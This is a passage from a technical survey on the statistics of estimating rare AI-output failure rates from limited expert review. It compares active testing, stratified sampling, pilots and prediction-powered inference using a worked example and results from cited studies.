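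In tests on images, the bias was usually worth accepting. Kossen and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 2,000 examples that included no sevens, then estimated its loss on 60,000 digits that did include them. The surrogate also started without any examples of sevens, but learned about them from the new labels. Its estimates had a lower mean squared error than those from LURE or uniform sampling. LURE's error jumped in some runs, typically when the reviewed digit was ambiguous or mislabeled.

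### When updating the surrogate helped

The test with the missing sevens is also the clearest case for adapting. Kossen and colleagues found that both LURE and the surrogate's own estimate did badly there unless the surrogate was retrained during the test. But sevens make up about a tenth of all digits, so even a few dozen labels would include some.

Retraining the surrogate mattered much less when it started with good information. The largest tests in *Active Testing* used classifiers trained on 50,000 images. Active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as uniform sampling on two simpler datasets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The surrogates were not retrained on the new labels, so the savings came from good initial predictions of which images the classifier would get wrong. In a similar experiment the following year, the average prediction of a fixed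 surrogate with no test labels was more accurate than LURE with up to 50 labels.

Marchant and Rubinstein give the best evidence on adapting the selection to earlier labels when one class is very rare. They tested seven pools, including one of 676,267 product pairs with 3,381 non-matches for every match. After 2,000 labels, their adaptive method had the lowest error or tied for it on six of the seven pools. It did about as well as fixed importance sampling when the classifier's scores were accurate from the start. Most of the results are for F1, but Marchant and Rubinstein report similar trends for accuracy, which is one minus the failure rate.

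Adapting after every label is also awkward to organise. If three experts each take half an hour per output, two would have to wait while the third works. Marchant and Rubinstein instead update after each batch of labels, and recommend small batches as a compromise between efficiency and letting people work in parallel.

### Tests on large language models

In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) avoided repeatedly training a large surrogate. They used a language model as the surrogate, gave it a small number of randomly chosen labelled examples in its prompt, and did not update it afterwards. In the main tests, the surrogates and the models under test were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion or 70 billion parameters. The tasks were to classify sentences from film reviews, financial news and a white-supremacist forum, and to tell subjective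 sentences from objective ones.

LURE reduced the estimation error by a median of 32% compared with uniform sampling, across all combinations of task, model and surrogate and budgets of 1 to 400 labels. If the figure refers to squared error, the stated measure, uniform sampling would need about 1.5 times as many labels to match LURE. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well even for testing a model ten times its size. Averaging the surrogate's predictions, which had beaten LURE on images, usually did much worse here because the surrogates were cruder.

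LURE failed in one case, when the 70-billion-parameter model was its own surrogate in a test on film reviews. Berrada and colleagues checked the 136 sentences whose labels the model had considered least likely and found that 67% of the labels were wrong, rising to 75% among the worst 45. When they removed all 136 sentences, the problem disappeared. A good surrogate gives an easy sentence little chance of review, so if the sentence is reviewed and its label is wrong, the large apparent error also gets a large weight.

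Expert mistakes would have the same effect in a review of rare failures. Under the square-root rule, an expert who wrongly rejected one cleared output would add 0.47 percentage points to the estimate, so a second opinion on every reported failure is even more important.

Berrada and colleagues also estimate the error from a single run by resampling the weighted labels many times and measuring how much their average varies. This gives approximate 95% intervals for the estimator's mean squared error, not for the failure rate. The intervals contained the true value 88% of the time, and about 94% of the time in most runs once there were 100 labels. The method has no theoretical guarantee because each draw depends on earlier ones.

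Resampling would be less reliable for rare failures, because it can't reproduce failures that the sample missed. In the example, about 70% of samples under the square-root rule contain no doubtful or cleared failures. For those samples, resampling would give a standard error of about 0.025 percentage points, half the true value.

Liu and colleagues tested models that answer in free text. They first adapted LURE in two ways, measuring the surrogate's uncertainty either word fragment by word fragment or by how much the meaning varied between repeated answers. With 100 labels, neither version beat uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. Differences in wording inflate the fragment-based measure, but the meaning-based version also failed, so Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to LURE's weights. A small surrogate often has low uncertainty about a question that the larger model gets wrong,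 and when such a question is selected for review, it gets a large weight.

Their stratified design, with quotas set from the small model's answers, did better. It needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than uniform sampling (22.9% fewer on average) to reach the same mean squared error. On one set of academic questions, it needed 144 labels instead of 200. Part of the advantage may come from the large offset in its quotas, which keeps all the weights close to 1. LURE might also have avoided its worst losses if a large share of its draws had been uniform.

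All of these tests used questions with known answers. Berrada and colleagues used classification tasks, and Liu and colleagues used a program to extract each final answer and compare it with the answer key. Neither study was about rare failures. Liu and colleagues call open-ended text an unsolved case, because noise in judging the answers can hide the estimator's error. *Generative Active Testing* (2026) converts open-ended answers into true-or-false statements so that LURE can handle them. This conversion should work better for factual questions than for deciding whether a biology protocol is dangerous.

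Both studies also fixed the selection chances or quotas before collecting the main batch of labels. They support using a model's predictions to choose what experts read, but they offer little evidence on whether to keep changing the plan as the experts work.

### When a pilot finds no failures

The simplest adaptive design uses a pilot to set Neyman quotas for the remaining reviews, which means that a group with no failures in the pilot gets no more reviews. For yes-or-no labels, Yamin gives the chance that a pilot of *m* reviews finds no variation at all in a group with failure rate *f*:

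*f*ᵐ + (1 − *f*)ᵐ

Suppose the team in the example spends 150 of its 500 reviews on a pilot, 50 in each group. The chance that all 50 labels in a group are the same is under 2% for flagged outputs, 90% for doubtful ones and 99.9% for cleared ones. In most pilots, then, reviewers find failures only among flagged outputs, and the formula assigns all 350 remaining reviews to that group.

If the pilot does find a failure, the team will overestimate the standard deviation instead. One failure in 50 gives an estimate of 0.14, while the true value is 0.045 for doubtful outputs and 0.0047 for cleared ones. A pilot of this size cannot estimate either group's value accurately, because the estimate can only be zero or at least 0.14. The team would have to review 45,000 cleared outputs to expect one failure among them.

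Cai and Rafi found that small pilots are especially likely to mislead when outcomes have high *kurtosis*, which means rare extreme values account for most of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A label that is 1 for one output in a thousand and 0 otherwise has a kurtosis of about 1,000.

Giving the doubtful and cleared groups no further reviews does little harm in the example, because they contain only 20 failures. But the team can't tell this from the pilot. If the grader had cleared 1,000 failures instead of two, a pilot of 50 cleared outputs would still include none of them 57% of the time. The team would then spend the rest of its budget elsewhere and report a failure rate that left out about 90% of the failures.

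The pilot also causes bias if the team pools pilot labels with later ones. A group whose pilot contains no failures gets no more reviews, so its estimate stays at zero. A group whose pilot contains a failure gets many more reviews, which bring down its high initial estimate. Both effects lower the pooled estimate, which in the example would average 0.084% instead of 0.1%. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* reports that intervals from pooled labels also contain the true value less often than they should.

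As a remedy, LURE suggests making a separate unbiased estimate from each stage and averaging the estimates using weights fixed in advance. This works only if every group gets at least one review after the pilot.

### Offsets and floors

A *floor* is a minimum number of reviews or a minimum chance of selection. An *offset* is an amount added to an estimate so that it can't be zero. The table shows how different rules would divide the remaining 350 reviews if the pilot found four failures, all in flagged outputs. The standard errors assume that the team fixed the final quotas in advance.

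| Rule | Final reviews: flagged / doubtful / cleared | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Use the pilot's estimates as they are | 400 / 50 / 50 | 0.084 |
| Review at least 100 outputs per group | 300 / 100 / 100 | 0.061 |
| Add half a failure and half an acceptable output to each group's count | 60 / 81 / 359 | 0.061 |
| Add 0.01 to each standard deviation | 128 / 75 / 297 | 0.058 |
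| Add 50 imaginary reviews per group with the failure rates expected beforehand | 161 / 166 / 173 | 0.050 |
| Ignore the pilot and divide all 500 equally | 167 / 167 / 166 | 0.050 |

Every remedy improves on the raw estimates, but none beats equal quotas. Quotas also depend on group size, so adding the same amount to every group affects the larger groups' quotas more. Adding half a failure to the cleared group, which has 90,000 outputs, makes it look like the main source of variance, so it gets most of the reviews.

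Liu and colleagues tried five offsets for their standard deviations. Values from 0.5 to 1 worked about equally well, with a mean squared error around 84% of uniform sampling's, but an offset of 5 raised this to 87.6%. All five are far too large for rare failures, as the earlier calculation with 0.75 showed.

Yamin points out that a fixed floor has to be a compromise, because a high floor wastes reviews after an informative pilot and a low one gives weak protection. In a two-group experiment, for example, guaranteeing each group 5% of the observations still allows a variance more than five times the highest possible with an equal split.

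Yamin's own rule calculates a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and, with two groups, applies the Neyman formula to the midpoints of the intervals. After a small pilot, the intervals are wide and the split stays close to equal. As the intervals narrow, the split moves towards the Neyman quotas.

In simulations based on four field experiments, with a pilot of 30, the raw Neyman formula sometimes left a group with no observations. In a stratified design where this didn't happen, it still raised the variance by 72% on average over the best possible split. The cautious rule was never more than 0.09 percentage points worse than ignoring the pilot. With a pilot of 500 in the stratified design, it achieved 47% of the available gain, compared with 31% for the raw formula. But a review team with only 500 labels in total can't use them all on a pilot. Yamin's rule of thumb for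 two groups would give a pilot of about 63 labels. Divided equally among the three groups in the example, a pilot of that size would find a doubtful failure only about 4% of the time.

The imaginary reviews in the table follow an approach that Marchant and Rubinstein use. Their surrogate divides the pool into 256 groups by classifier score and starts each group with counts based on those scores, so a few clean labels can't reduce a group's estimated rate to zero. It also shares information between neighbouring groups. The method works well in the example because the expected rates happen to be correct. If the grader's scores wrongly suggested that cleared outputs never fail, the imaginary reviews would contain the same error, and only a floor would keep real reviews going to those outputs.

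## How much can automatic scores add to a few expert labels?

In most of the designs so far, the team uses the grader's scores to choose which outputs the experts read, then estimates the failure rate from the experts' labels alone. The team can also use the scores in the estimate itself. Since the grader has scored all 100,000 outputs, the team can take the average score as a first guess at the failure rate and correct it with the expert labels, as Mozer and colleagues did with essay marks. This can save most of the expert reviews if the scores predict the labels well, but when failures are rare it usually saves few, and a careless correction makes the estimate much worse.

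### Correcting the average score

Write *gᵢ* for the grader's score for output *i*, between 0 (acceptable) and 1 (failure). The corrected estimate is

estimate = (1/*N*) × Σ *gᵢ* + (1/*N*) × Σ (*yᵢ* − *gᵢ*)/*πᵢ*

where the first sum runs over the whole pool and the second over the reviewed outputs. The difference *yᵢ* − *gᵢ* is the *residual*, the amount by which the score missed the label. In a uniform sample, the second term is simply the average residual among the reviewed outputs.

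The estimate is unbiased because the *πᵢ* cancel on average, as in the Horvitz-Thompson estimator:

average estimate = (1/*N*) × Σ *gᵢ* + (1/*N*) × Σ (*yᵢ* − *gᵢ*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *yᵢ* = *p*

The scores cancel too, so even random scores would leave the average estimate at *p*. But the team has to finalize the scores before the review. If it retrains the grader on the expert labels and then uses the same labels to correct the new scores, the residuals will look smaller than they are.

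A poor grader does its harm through the variance. If the team decides independently whether to review each output, the variance is

variance = (1/*N*²) × Σ (*yᵢ* − *gᵢ*)² × (1/*πᵢ* − 1)

Without scores, *yᵢ*² replaces (*yᵢ* − *gᵢ*)². The correction therefore helps only if the residuals are smaller overall than the labels, 99.9% of which are already zero.

The grader in the example fails this test if the team counts each flagged output as a failure and every other output as acceptable. It makes 920 false alarms and misses 20 failures, so 940 residuals are 1 or −1, whereas only 100 labels are 1. With 500 uniform reviews, the correction triples the standard error, from 0.141 to 0.43 percentage points. The corrected estimate can also be negative. The average verdict over the pool is 1%, and if the sample happens to contain eight flagged outputs instead of the expected five, and one of them is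 a failure, the seven false alarms lower the estimate by 7/500, or 1.4 percentage points, to −0.4%.

### Prediction-powered inference

Correcting the average score with a uniform sample is called *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. A later version adds a tuning weight λ, which sets how far the estimate relies on the scores:

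estimate = average label in the sample + λ × (average score in the pool − average score in the sample)

At λ = 0 the scores have no effect, and λ = 1 gives the full correction. The best weight is the covariance of labels and scores divided by the variance of the scores. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that with this weight the variance is never higher than without the scores, and that the scores can multiply the value of each expert label by at most

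1/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between scores and labels. More scores don't raise this limit. They also prove that, for yes-or-no scores and a uniform sample, no other unbiased estimator does better unless it models how the labels depend on the prompts.

When failures are rare, ρ² has a simple approximation. Let *recall* be the share of failures that the grader flags, and *precision* the share of its flags that are right. The covariance of flags and labels is then about recall × *p*, the variance of the flags is about recall × *p*/precision, and the variance of the labels is about *p*. Squaring the covariance and dividing by the two variances leaves

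ρ² ≈ recall × precision

The grader in the example has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, so ρ² is about 0.06. At that value, 500 expert labels combined with the grader's scores are about as informative as 534 expert labels alone. The best tuning weight is 0.08, so each flag counts as an 8% chance of failure rather than a certain failure.

Low recall is as damaging as low precision. A stricter grader might flag only 20 outputs, all of them failures, and miss the other 80. It would agree with the experts on 99.92% of the pool, but the 80 missed failures would still have residuals of 1, and experts would still find them only by chance. With this grader, 500 labels are worth 625 without it.

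| Scores used to correct 500 uniform reviews | Standard error (percentage points) | Equivalent number of labels without scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.141 | 500 |
| Flags as verdicts, full correction | 0.43 | 54 |
| Flags with the best tuning weight | 0.137 | 534 |
| Strict grader: 20 failures caught, no false alarms | 0.126 | 625 |
| Ideal grader: 80 failures caught, no false alarms | 0.063 | 2,500 |

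Even the ideal grader in the bottom row, used this way, gives a less precise estimate than the real grader does when the team uses it to choose the sample with the square-root rule (standard error 0.049).

The third row also assumes that the team knows the best tuning weight. In practice, the team would calculate the weight from the sample, but 61% of uniform samples contain no failures. In those samples the calculated covariance is zero, so the weight is zero and the estimate is zero, as it would be without a grader.

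### Why a weaker judge can at most double the labels

Dorner and colleagues studied how far a language model can replace experts in judging a newer model that may be better than the judge. Their main theorem covers yes-or-no scores. Let *b* be the share of outputs that are truly good, and the agreement rate be the share on which the judge's verdict matches the true label. If the agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than *b*, then ρ² is at most one half, and the judge's scores can at most double the value of each expert label.

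The theorem assumes that the expert labels come from a uniform random sample and that the estimate is unbiased. Dorner and colleagues interpret the condition on agreement to mean that the judge is worse at judging than the model is at its task. This interpretation makes most sense when the two tasks are about equally hard. For instance, in a test with two possible answers, the agreement rate is the judge's own accuracy.

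Their set-up includes safety tests, where safe outputs count as good, so the condition is easy to check for rare failures. In the example, *b* is 99.9% and the grader's flags agree with the experts on 99.06% of outputs. The theorem applies because this agreement is lower than *b*. Passing every output would give 99.9% agreement, so for rare failures the condition covers every grader that is no more accurate than passing everything, however capable the model behind it. To fall outside the condition, a grader would have to make fewer than 100 mistakes in 100,000 outputs, counting both false alarms and misses.

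The approximation for ρ² shows why the limit is two. The grader's mistakes are its false alarms plus the failures it misses. If it makes at least as many mistakes as there are failures, it must raise at least as many false alarms as the failures it catches. Its precision is then at most 50%. Since recall is at most 100%, the product of precision and recall is at most one half.

So the theorem applies to rare yes-or-no failures, and most real graders will fall well short of its limit. The limit is higher for a grader that makes fewer mistakes. If the grader makes ε times as many mistakes as there are failures, with ε no more than 1, the limit is 2/ε. A grader could make at most 24 mistakes in the whole pool to match the square-root rule's 8.2-fold gain by correction alone. Dorner and colleagues note that larger gains are possible where judging is much easier than doing the task, or where there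 is plenty of data to train a specialised judge.

The theorem does not limit unequal sampling, which is why the square-root rule exceeds two with the same poor grader. Stratifying by topic can also exceed two, because a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger on some topics. Dorner and colleagues looked for this in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The limit stayed below two in every subject when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, but exceeded two in six subjects when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4.

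The main experiments used a judge's answers in place of the answer key. The value of a label stayed below two, and often well below it, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the value somewhat, to slightly above two when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate. All these models got far more than one answer in a thousand wrong, so the experiments are better evidence about ordinary accuracy tests than about rare failures.

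### Reviewing the outputs that the grader probably got wrong

PPI chooses outputs for expert review at random. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, keep the correction but send more reviews to outputs whose scores are likely to be wrong. By the same argument as for importance sampling, the variance is lowest when an output's chance of review is proportional to the square root of its expected squared residual. An expert label therefore adds nothing when the grader is certain to be right about an output, even if that output is certain to be a failure.

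They tested the method on data with known answers by building 90% confidence intervals and counting how many labels each method needed to reach the same interval width.

| Quantity estimated | Labels saved against a plain random sample | Labels saved against PPI |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messages after the 2020 election | Over 85% | About 25% |
| Approval of Donald Trump's messages | Over 70% | About 25% |
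| Relationship between age and income in census data | About 80% | Over 60% |
| Association between two properties of proteins | Over 75% | 20–25% |

For Biden, the method needed about 15% as many labels as a plain sample and 75% as many as PPI, so PPI must have needed about 20% as many as a plain sample. Most of the saving therefore came from the correction, and choosing whom to ask added only a little. The model predicted people's answers from their backgrounds, including political affiliation. Opinions about a president are common and fairly predictable from this information.

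In the example, by contrast, choosing outputs by the square-root rule saves 88% of the labels, while correcting a uniform sample saves about 6%. If the team does both, using the group failure rates of 8%, 0.2% and 0.002% as scores, the correction lowers the standard error only from 0.0494 to 0.0491 percentage points. Correction also adds little once the team has formed fine strata from the same scores.

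The standard settings of active statistical inference would also work poorly for this team. For yes-or-no labels, Zrnic and Candès use the likelier answer as the prediction and define uncertainty as twice the smaller of the two probabilities. No output in the example has more than an 8% chance of failure, so the prediction is "acceptable" for every output and the correction disappears. Each output's chance of review is then proportional to its probability of failure. This is the proportional rule, whose standard error of 0.141 is no better than that of uniform sampling. Their theorem leads to the square-root rule here, and the choice between the two rules matters far less when both answers are common.

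The method can also update the model as labels arrive, as long as each prediction uses only earlier labels. To test this, Zrnic and Candès started the election survey with a model trained on ten people. Without updates, choosing people by the model's uncertainty could do worse than PPI. With an update after every 100 answers, the method needed about 30% fewer labels than PPI for Biden and 35% fewer for Trump. As with other adaptive designs, updates would help less if failures were rare.

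Prediction-Powered Active Testing, the method of Ashouritaklimi and colleagues, adds the same kind of correction to LURE, the estimator for chances that change with every label. It replaces each label by

*yᵢ* − λ × (*gᵢ* − average score in the pool)

and applies the LURE weights to the result. The subtracted part averages zero over the pool, so the estimate stays unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. The method also chooses outputs by the expected size of this corrected label. An output with a score of zero and no apparent chance of failure still has a corrected label of λ times the average score, so as long as λ isn't zero it keeps some chance of review. With λ = 1 in the example, that would be about 1/270 of a flagged output's chance.

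Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suggest fixing λ at 1 for a good grader and at ½ for a doubtful one. If scores and labels vary on a similar scale, λ = 1 lowers the variance when the correlation between the uncorrected estimate and the correction is above ½, and λ = ½ does so when it is above ¼. With rare failures, flags and labels vary on different scales, because the grader raises ten times as many flags as there are failures. In a uniform sample from the example, any λ above 0.16 makes the estimate worse than no correction, and λ = ½ multiplies the variance by 2.7. The team should first convert the flags into realistic probabilities. It could instead estimate λ from the labels as they come in. This adds a bias that shrinks as labels accumulate, but the estimate of λ will also be poor if there are only a handful of failures.

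In tests on tabular and image data, the method estimated models' errors more accurately than earlier forms of active testing. Its confidence intervals were also narrower and reached their stated coverage with substantially fewer labels. The tests don't show how well it would work when failures are as rare as one in a thousand.

### When the scores are overconfident

An overconfident score can leave an output with both a large residual and a tiny chance of review, which gives it a large weight. In plain importance sampling, only failures can make the estimate jump in this way, but with the correction, false alarms can too. Suppose the grader is almost certain that an acceptable output is a failure, so the output has a one in 1,000 chance of review. If the team draws it, the correction subtracts 1,000 failures from the estimate, or one percentage point, and a true rate of 0.1% would come out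 at about −0.9%.

Zrnic and Candès protect against this by mixing in uniform draws, which make up half of all draws by default when the model is updated along the way. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, use data to choose the mixture. To show the problem, they trained the model for the election survey on a small dataset. Over 500 trials, choosing people by the model's uncertainty gave less accurate and more variable estimates than uniform sampling, and the robust version did better than both.

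It works by drawing a path from the team's preferred chances of review, *πᵢ*, to uniform ones, with the same expected number of reviews at every point. A linear path averages the two chances. A geometric path multiplies powers of them, *πᵢ*^(1−*t*) × *u*^*t*, where *u* is the uniform chance and *t* runs from 0 to 1, and then rescales the result to fit the budget. The team estimates each output's squared residual, *êᵢ*², from old data or a first batch of labels, and picks the point on the path with the lowest value of

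Σ *êᵢ*²/*πᵢ*(*t*) + *c* × √(Σ 1/*πᵢ*(*t*)²)

The first sum is the part of the variance that depends on the chances of review. The second is the most that errors in the *êᵢ*² could add to that variance if their total size is at most *c*. It rises steeply when any output has a very small chance of review, so a larger *c* generally moves the design towards uniform sampling. Li and colleagues suggest setting *c* by cross-validation, trying several values on held-out data.

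The shape of the path matters a good deal in the example. If the team starts from the proportional rule, the best point on the linear path has a standard error of 0.059 percentage points. The halfway point on the geometric path is the square-root rule, with chances proportional to √*pᵢ*, and its standard error is 0.049 percentage points.

Finding that point is harder. Li and colleagues prove that in large samples their estimate is no worse than either end of the path, provided the team's choice of *t* approaches the best one. When failures are rare, a first batch of labels is a poor basis for choosing *t*, for the same reason that a small pilot is. The guarantee is also weak for this purpose, because a design no worse than uniform sampling may still have a relative error of 141%.

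Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, drop the assumption that an item's chance of review should rise in a straight line with its uncertainty. OPAL instead fits a smooth curve from uncertainty to chance of review, chosen to give the lowest estimated variance within the budget. This is a convex optimisation problem, so a computer can solve it reliably. In principle the curve could follow a square root, which would remove the weakness of the proportional rule. But the low end of the curve determines how many cleared outputs the experts read, and fitting it well requires knowing how often the grader is wrong there.

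OPAL can also estimate quantities other than an average. Ma and Candès used chest X-rays to compare the odds of an enlarged heart in patients above and below 40. With budgets of 10% to 20% of the images, OPAL's estimates were as accurate as those from a uniform sample with nearly three times as many labels. OPAL also did better than PPI and the proportional rule. Those budgets are much larger than the one in the example, which is only 0.5% of the pool.

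When a team compares failure rates between groups, the best chance of review for each output depends on the size of its group. Suppose the team is comparing two languages, with 90% of the outputs in one of them, and suspects that their failure rates are similar. By Ma and Candès's formula, an output in the smaller language should be nine times as likely to be reviewed as an equally doubtful output in the larger one. A sample designed to estimate the overall failure rate would give both outputs the same chance.

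### Paying for the grader and the expert from one budget

All these methods take the size of the pool as given. If the team can generate more outputs, it also has to decide how many to have graded for each one that an expert reads. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out the answer from the prices. Let an expert label cost *cₕ* and a score cost *c₉*, let *V* be the variance of the labels, and let *M* be the average squared residual. If experts review outputs at random, the best share to review is

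√((*c₉*/*cₕ*) × *M*/(*V* − *M*))

The grader is worth using only if *M* is below *V* × *cₕ*/(*cₕ* + *c₉*). Otherwise the team should spend its whole budget on expert labels. The flags in the example, taken as verdicts, fail this test even if they are free, because *M* (0.0094) is greater than *V* (0.001).

With the group failure rates as scores, *M* is about 94% of *V* and the grader passes. Suppose an expert label costs $90, as in the middle row of the earlier cost table, and a score costs a third of a cent. Under the formula, experts review one output in 43, and the variance is about 6% lower than if the same money were spent on expert labels alone. A cheaper grader would hardly help, because this one is already almost free.

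The gain is much larger when the chance of review can differ between outputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this chance should be proportional to the square root of the expected squared residual, up to a maximum of 1, with a multiplier that depends on the prices of grading and expert review. For a budget of $45,000, this rule gives about 59,000 graded outputs and 498 expert reviews. Experts would read about one in 5 flagged outputs, one in 29 doubtful outputs and one in 277 cleared outputs. Grading costs about $200 in total, and the variance is 8.2 times lower than with 500 uniform reviews. A pool of 100,000 is therefore larger than the team needs at these prices, though grading the extra outputs costs only about $140.

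Angelopoulos and colleagues also simulated cases in which they knew all these quantities. The benefit disappeared when the grader's squared error was large compared with the variance of the labels, and grew when the grader was much more reliable on some items than on others. They point out that a real team doesn't know the grader's error at the start and has to use some of its labels to estimate it.

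*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for teams with a choice of automatic graders. For each item, the method selects a cheap grader, an expensive one or both, and then sets the probability that an expert reads the item. The researchers tested it with two graders on four problems, such as checking AI-written summaries of hospital laboratory results, in 47 combinations of problem, prices and budget.

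| Method | Interval width compared with expert labels alone |
|---|---|
| Choice of graders for each item | 20% narrower |
| Active statistical inference, expensive grader | 13% narrower |
| PPI with a tuning weight, expensive grader | 8% narrower |
| PPI without a tuning weight, expensive grader | 5% narrower |
| PPI without a tuning weight, cheap grader | 5% wider |

The intervals were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, and the new method's did so 91% of the time on average. Coverage varied between combinations by about five percentage points, roughly what chance alone would produce with 25 trials per combination. In the hospital test, half the cases contained deliberately altered records, so errors were common.

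A similar arrangement could help the team in the example if it had a better but slower grader. At 33 cents an output, running that grader on the whole pool would cost $33,000, which is most of the budget for expert labels. Running it only on the 10,000 flagged and doubtful outputs would cost $3,300. That money could instead buy 37 expert labels, so the grader would have to raise precision or recall a good deal to be worth it.

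The reported savings also leave out the labels needed for calibration, in which Brawand and colleagues used a set of fully labelled items to learn where each grader goes wrong. Narrowing an interval by 20% would otherwise take about 56% more labels. A team with 500 labels in total therefore loses this gain once it uses about 180 of them only for calibration. Calibration is easier to justify when the team will use the same graders for many later reviews, although Brawand and colleagues warn that a change in the outputs can make it out of date.

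## Do the more elaborate methods beat simple stratified sampling?

When failures are common, the more elaborate methods often do not beat simple stratified sampling. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Yang Liu, Ran Zou, Zhengtao Gui and Chao Xue, October 2026) compares corrections, score-based quotas, pilots and active inference with a simple stratified sample. Several methods that comfortably beat uniform sampling did worse than the stratified sample. These results apply only partly when one output in a thousand fails, because stratified sampling is then hardly better than uniform sampling.

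### The data and the reference method

The researchers used datasets in which people had already labelled every item. They hid the labels, let each method choose some to reveal, and compared its estimate with the average over the whole dataset.

Three of the collections record which of two AI answers people preferred: AlpacaFarm (648 pairs), Chatbot Arena (2,870) and HelpSteer3 (2,017). Two language models, Mistral and Qwen, scored every pair. The researchers also estimated how much better GPT-4 models did against one group of Arena opponents than against another, bringing the number of preference tests to eight.

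The fourth collection comes from *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022). In it, 19 systems answered the same 1,000 questions and cited a Wikipedia passage as evidence for each answer. Five people judged whether the passage supported the answer, and the majority judgment became the label. An automatic grader called AutoAIS also scored every answer.

The reference method is stratified sampling with proportional quotas. It sorts the outputs by score and divides them into ten equal strata, without needing a pilot or a fitted model. In the main tests, the budget covered a quarter of the pool, which meant 250 labels for each question-answering system, 25 from each stratum of 100 answers.

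The researchers counted every pilot label towards the budget. They compared ways of calculating an estimate on the same labels, and compared sets of quotas using the same calculation.

The choice of reference matters because almost any sensible use of the scores will beat a uniform sample, which ignores them. In further tests that labelled 5% of each pool, the reference method had a lower MSE than a sample that ignored the scores, by 32% to 66% on the 19 systems and by 6% to 36% on the preference tests. The gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the scores.

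A method that beats uniform sampling by 30% could therefore be worse than stratified sampling with ten strata. Liu and colleagues, a different team, report that with 70 labels, their method's MSE was up to 28% lower than uniform sampling's. But on academic questions, their quotas did only 8% better than proportional quotas in the same strata.

### Correcting the estimate after stratifying

The researchers used all the labels to calculate the best possible linear correction for each stratum, which would have lowered the reference method's MSE by a further 1.00% to 5.27%. A real team has to fit the correction to its own sample instead. A cautious version that penalises large adjustments ranged from 2.5% better than the reference to 0.5% worse.

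Correction adds little here because stratifying already uses most of the information in the scores. In the preference tests without score strata, one simple recalibration of the scores lowered MSE by 5.5% to 38.4%. With ten strata, the effect of the same recalibration ranged from a 0.8% reduction in MSE to a 0.5% increase.

Fitting can also increase error when labels are scarce. With 5% of the pool labelled, fitting a separate correction in each stratum raised MSE by 14% to 20% on the question-answering systems. On the preference tests, it raised MSE by at least 30% and more than doubled it in the worst case.

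### Quotas based on the grader's confidence

Next, the researchers kept the ten strata but replaced proportional quotas with Neyman quotas, using the scores to predict how much the labels would vary. If the average score in a stratum was 0.9, for example, they assumed that people would accept 90% of the answers in it.

These quotas lowered MSE for 13 of the 19 systems, but the effects ranged from a 49.5% cut to a 71.7% rise. For the system with the 49.5% cut, the labels within each of the five lowest-scoring strata were identical, presumably because people had rejected every answer, yet proportional quotas spent half the budget on those strata.

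In the worst case, scores in the highest-scoring stratum were close to 1, so the rule predicted almost no variation there and cut the stratum's quota from 25 reviews to 5. But people had accepted only 77% of the answers in that stratum, and the cut made its contribution to the variance more than six times as large.

The overconfidence probably comes from how this system chose its evidence. It retrieved 50 passages for each answer and cited the one with the highest AutoAIS score, so the selection itself raised its scores. Only one other system chose its evidence this way, and it had the second-largest rise, 51.3%. Bohnet and colleagues had already found that people rated both systems lower than their AutoAIS scores would suggest. A team that has filtered its outputs with a grader should be wary of using the same grader's confidence to set quotas.

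The problem also occurs in image classification. On one dataset in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024), Neyman quotas gave too few labels to the most confident stratum, where the results varied considerably. On another, the quotas helped a great deal by moving labels away from confident predictions that were nearly always right.

Liu, Zou, Gui and Xue tested the effect of confidence directly by adjusting the scores. Making the scores more extreme raised MSE in 26 of 27 tests, and making them less extreme lowered it in 20.

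### Learning the quotas from a pilot

For each question-answering system, the researchers used 50 of the 250 labels for a proportional pilot. From the pilot, they estimated how much the gap between score and label varied within each stratum, then set each stratum's quota for the other 200 labels.

The result depended heavily on the method used to combine the two batches. One unbiased method counts the pilot labels only for the answers they belong to and uses the second batch to estimate the rest. It did not beat the reference on any of the 19 systems. Another unbiased method, which combines the batches with weights fixed in advance, beat the reference on one system. Pooling all the labels in each stratum beat the reference on 14 systems, despite a bias of up to 1.83 percentage points.

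The table compares three ways of setting the quotas for the second batch, all with pooled labels.

| Quotas for the second batch | Systems with lower MSE than the reference | Share of 95% intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|
| From the scores | 17 of 19 | 93.8–95.1% |
| From the pilot | 14 of 19 | 75.2–91.2% |
| Average of the two | 17 of 19 | 88.1–93.5% |

Score-based quotas beat pilot-based quotas on every system. They also did better here than in the earlier test without a pilot, probably because the pilot guaranteed five reviews in every stratum. The averaged quotas had the lowest MSE on 17 systems, with a median 7.4% below that of the score-based quotas. On the preference tests, averaging beat score-based quotas in only one of eight cases.

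The intervals failed for two reasons. The first is that the estimated variance was usually too low and occasionally far too high. The fixed-weight method's estimate and variance estimate are both unbiased, but its intervals contained the true value only 85.0% to 93.0% of the time. The median variance estimate was 55% to 75% of the true variance. Using the true variance instead raised coverage to between 94.0% and 95.2%.

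The second cause is the bias that pooling adds. Even with the true variance, pooled intervals under pilot-based quotas contained the true value as little as 86.8% of the time on some systems. Removing the bias as well raised this to about 95%.

### Active inference and the choice of the best system

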